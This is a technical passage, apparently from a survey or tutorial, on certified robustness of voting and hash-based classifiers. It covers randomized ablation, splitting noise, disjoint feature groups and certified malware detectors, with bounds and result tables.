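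$$|p_c(x) - p_c(x')| \le \Pr_T\left[T(x) \ne T(x')\right] \le \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest value this probability takes for any $x'$ within the budget. The argument assumes nothing about $f$, which can be as fragile as any other network.

If label $A$ wins at $x$, it loses at most $\Delta$ and any rival $B$ gains at most $\Delta$. The input therefore has a certificate if

$$p_A(x) - p_B(x) > 2\Delta \quad \text{for every other label } B.$$

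A vote share above $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ is always enough for the guarantee, and with two labels this proof also requires it. When $\Delta$ reaches one half, this proof gives no guarantee, even if the vote is unanimous.

In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 photograph hashed with 64 random hyperplanes, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 leaves the hash unchanged in 71 percent of draws. So $\Delta = 0.29$, and a perturbation of this length cannot change a label that has more than 79 percent of the votes.

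### Why knowing the system does not help

A vote share is an average over all possible draws, so it is fixed for each input. A white-box attacker can know $f$ and the hash family, compute the vote shares exactly, and search for the worst $x'$ with unlimited computing power. The inequality holds for every input within the budget, including that $x'$.

With voting, the draws in which the hash changes can differ for each $x'$, and the attacker gains at most the votes from those draws. No single draw has to keep every $x'$ in the same bucket as $x$.

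This requires that the attacker cannot predict the draws. If the defender reuses the same random seed for every input, the attacker again faces a fixed set of hashes.

There is also a practical difficulty: $f$ has to work with hash functions it has never seen before. A network cannot interpret sixty-four bits from new hyperplanes unless it also receives the hyperplanes. Bit sampling and grids are easier to use because their output can keep the layout of the input, and two published methods amount to voting over these hashes.

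### Randomized ablation is bit sampling

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep $k$ randomly chosen pixels of an image and blank out the rest. In LSH terms, this is bit sampling without replacement, with whole pixels instead of bits. If the attacker changes at most $\rho$ of $d$ pixels, by any amount, the hashes agree whenever the kept pixels miss all the changed ones:

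$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \bigg/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The ablation method encodes a grey value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and a missing pixel as $(0, 0)$, so that the network can distinguish missing pixels from black ones. A rival method from the same year replaced the dropped pixels with random values, so the network could not tell real pixels from noise. The rival method's median certificate on MNIST covered 4 pixels, compared with 8 for ablation.

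The table gives their main results. The last column shows the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images are both correctly labelled and certified.

| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
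| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The number of pixels kept sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Keeping 5 pixels of an MNIST digit gave 32 percent accuracy. Keeping 100 gave 98.8 percent, but the median certificate fell to 4 pixels because each sample was more likely to include a changed pixel. At the best setting of 45, certifying 8 changes requires about 88 percent of the votes. From 12 changes on, $\Delta$ exceeds one half, so no share of the votes is enough.

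Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with a black-box method, which needed a median of 31 changed pixels to succeed across 275 digits. The minimum number of pixel changes needed to fool the classifier on a typical digit therefore lies between 8 and 31. Part of that gap comes from the inequality, which assumes that every vote that can change does change. Other researchers later analysed the same kind of vote more tightly and raised the median MNIST certificate to 10 pixels.

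### Splitting noise is a random grid

For $\ell_1$ distance, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for $\ell_1$ Certified Robustness*, cut the range of each colour value at randomly placed borders a distance $2\lambda$ apart and replace the value with the middle of its interval. This is the randomly shifted grid with $w = 2\lambda$, so the collision bound for that grid gives

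$$\Delta \le \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_1}{2\lambda}.$$

An input is then safe up to an $\ell_1$ distance of $\lambda\,(p_A - p_B)$.

The bound holds even if the borders in different coordinates depend on each other, and Levine and Feizi use this to remove the randomness. They fix an offset for each coordinate in advance and shift all the borders together by one number. Image files have only 256 levels per colour, so only $2\lambda \cdot 255$ shifts matter. Running the network once for each shift gives the exact vote shares, with no sampling error and no random draw for an attacker to predict.

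Earlier methods added independent uniform noise to each colour value instead. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, using the best setting of each method at each distance.

| $\ell_1$ distance | Additive uniform noise | Splitting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 38.6 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 36.5 |

At the largest noise setting, certification took 0.41 seconds per image, against 13.44 seconds for additive noise with 100,000 samples. Grid cells are about 12 wide at that setting, while colour values only run from 0 to 1, so in any one draw only about one value in twelve has a border in its range. The classifier receives no information about the others. The classifier that did best at distance 4 correctly classified 55.0 percent of unaltered images.

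An $\ell_1$ distance of 4 is enough to move 1,020 of a photograph's 3,072 colour values by one brightness level each. The usual $\ell_\infty$ attack can move every value by 8/255, which produces an $\ell_1$ distance of 96. To cover that, this bound would need a grid more than 190 wide, and only about 16 values per draw would then give the classifier any information. Averaging over grids therefore protects against attackers whose total change is limited, but does little against those who may change every value slightly.

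These figures have become outdated only slowly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by following the noise through a linear approximation of the network, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. But the earlier $\ell_1$ methods in its comparison date from 2019 and 2020, and the best of them certifies 43.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images at distance 2, less than splitting noise achieved in 2021.

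### The numbers for Android malware

The ablation formula applies directly to yes-or-no features. Take the 13,596 features from the HashTran-DNN experiments and let each vote see 128 of them, the length of one row in that network's main bit-sampling setting. The bounds are:

| Features changed | $\Delta$ | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| 20 | 0.172 | 67.2% |
| 30 | 0.247 | 74.7% |
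| 50 | 0.377 | 87.7% |
| 73 | 0.4996 | 99.96% |
| 74 or more | above 0.5 | no certificate possible |

Ruling out every attack with ten changes requires only 59 percent of the votes, but this is difficult because apps have few features. If a malicious app has 50 of the 13,596 features, a random sample of 128 includes 0.47 of the app's features on average, and none in 62 percent of draws. Most votes would then rest entirely on features that the app lacks, and a benign app lacks most of them too.

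Basing each vote on more features gives it more information about the app but weakens the certificate. To keep $\Delta$ below one half for ten changes, a vote can use at most about 900 features, which would include on average just over three of the app's 50. For 100 changes the limit is 93 features, and only about one vote in three would include any of the app's features. This trade-off is poor for sparse data, and no choice of $k$ avoids it.

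### Certificates for a fixed set of hashes

A defender can still prove robustness without drawing new hashes for each input. Suppose the defender draws 256 hashes of 128 bits once, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The attacker may know all of this. Changing a feature can affect only the classifiers whose hash contains it, so the certificate depends on how many of the 256 classifiers a set of changes can affect.

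The 32,768 draws sample each feature 2.4 times on average, but unevenly. In a typical set of draws, the ten most-sampled features together appear about 93 times. Changing any ten features can therefore alter at most about 93 hashes, although ten features picked at random alter only 23 on average. If every altered hash moves a vote from the winner to the other label, the winner needs at least 222 of the 256 votes for a certificate.

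With twenty changes, the attacker can reach well over half of the 256 hashes by picking heavily sampled features that seldom share a hash, so counting the affected hashes gives no certificate even if the vote is unanimous. HashTran-DNN gets no certificate even for ten changes, because its later layers mix the rows.

Sampling with replacement wastes much of the margin. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features into separate groups, so that each feature reaches exactly one classifier. Ten changes can then alter only ten votes, so a class with 139 of 256 votes keeps its majority. In general, a prediction can withstand a number of changes equal to half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down after allowing for ties. Hammoudeh and Lowd also show that if groups overlap, finding the largest number of changes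 that can be certified is NP-hard in general.

The best variant adds a run-off between the two leading labels, so that votes for other labels still count. On CIFAR-10, it reached a median certificate of 13 pixels with 62.4 percent accuracy. At a median of 10 pixels, accuracy was 75.0 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for randomized ablation under the tighter analysis. Because each classifier also trains only on its own features, the same proof covers an attacker who corrupts those features in the training data.

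Spreading each group's pixels evenly over the image raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups. On tables of unrelated measurements, which have no spatial layout, random groups did as well as any, but the certificates were small. The median certificate covered 4 of 128 features on a weather data set and 3 of 352 on a house-price data set.

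Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) got a slightly larger certificate on MNIST without any voting in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. Their classifier, Box-NN, stores labelled boxes, each giving an allowed range for every pixel, and returns the label of the box whose ranges the image violates at the fewest pixels. Changing one pixel changes each box's violation count by at most one. So if the nearest box with another label has $m$ more violations than the chosen box, changing fewer than $m/2$ pixels cannot change the label.

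| Method | Median certificate on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Randomized ablation | 8 pixels |
| Randomized ablation, tighter analysis | 10 pixels |
| Separate feature groups, plain vote | 9 pixels |
| Separate feature groups, with run-off | 12 pixels |
| Box-NN | 13 pixels |

Box-NN is hard to train on datasets more complicated than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its success still suggests that a good part of the robustness comes from how the data is arranged. Pal and colleagues prove that, for any distance, a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a region far enough from the others.

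### Counting votes from a sample

Separate groups and the deterministic version of splitting noise give exact counts, but randomized ablation has far too many possible subsets of pixels to try them all. The defender instead samples some and computes a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which proposes better confidence intervals for noise-based certificates, still uses 10,000 samples per image, with a 0.1 percent risk of error.

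For the malware vote that needs a true share of 59.0 percent, the observed share at that risk must be about 60.5 percent with 10,000 samples. With 50 samples, it must be 82 percent, or 41 votes. A small sample is still valid, but it certifies far fewer inputs.

Sampling also affects the label itself. The certificate guarantees that the right label's true share of the vote stays above one half at $x'$, but that share might be only 50.1 percent. A sample of votes could then easily favour a wrong label, and an attacker who can resubmit the same input could keep doing so until one does. Levine and Feizi's procedure avoids most such errors by abstaining when the vote is too close. On MNIST, it abstained on 0.45 percent of unaltered digits at their best setting.

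Averaging takes much more computation than running an ordinary classifier. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's measurements, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.4 seconds by randomized ablation with 100,000 samples, and 0.007 seconds with 115 separate groups. Training takes longer with groups, about ten times as long in this case, though the classifiers can train in parallel.

### Certified malware detectors

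Several recent malware detectors come with certificates, and how much they prove depends on whether the proof fits the noise or the attack. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, describe Windows programs by 2,381 features in groups of about 50. For each of 50 votes, their detector blanks out 20 percent of the groups and adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. It then computes a certified $\ell_2$ radius as

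$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_{\text{lower}}$ the confidence bound on the winner's share and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function.

That formula comes from a theorem about Gaussian noise on every coordinate, and it fails here. A small decision tree, for example, might flag a program when one feature exceeds a positive threshold. If the program's value is barely above the threshold, the tree flags it in the 72 percent of draws that leave the feature without noise, and in about another 4 percent where the feature is noisy. With a share of 76 percent and $\sigma = 0.3$, the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But an arbitrarily small decrease puts the value below the threshold, and the share falls to about 4 percent.

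The vote-share inequality would be valid for this detector but useless. The detector keeps any given group in 80 percent of draws, so changing one group already gives $\Delta = 0.8$. To certify against even one changed group, it would have to keep fewer than half of the groups.

Giri and colleagues' experiments don't fill the gap. They rewrote malware with a metamorphic engine, a tool that changes a program's code but not its behaviour. Their undefended detector still caught 99.80 percent of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed one caught 99.86 percent. The smoothed detector did much better than the undefended one when they added random noise to the features, but an attacker would not choose changes at random.

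Detectors that read raw files need a different kind of vote, because inserting one byte shifts every later byte and would count as thousands of changes. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random bytes instead of blanking them out, so two files that differ by a few insertions or deletions can still give the classifier the same input. Its certificates cover edit distance, and its baseline is randomized ablation, which assumes a more restricted attacker.

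*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cuts each file into chunks of fixed size, classifies every chunk separately, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch no longer than a chunk can touch at most two chunks, so the attack can't overturn a lead of more than four votes. The proof is exact because there are few enough chunks to classify them all. The proof also covers attacks that insert content, but an attacker who appends enough benign-looking chunks will outvote the original ones.

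Attackers who can add a great deal are the main obstacle to all these schemes. A certificate for ten or 73 changes does not cover the unlimited mimicry attack that Li and colleagues used.

A monotone detector, whose malware score never falls when the attacker adds something, fits this kind of attacker better. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) combines a monotone classifier with features that the attacker can only increase. The paper also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten in this form with suitable feature processing. Its system, ERDALT, is designed to learn that processing from data.

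The guarantee covers any number of additions and doesn't require random draws or repeated votes. Herzog and colleagues explain that such detectors often do worse on unaltered apps because no feature can count as a sign that an app is benign.
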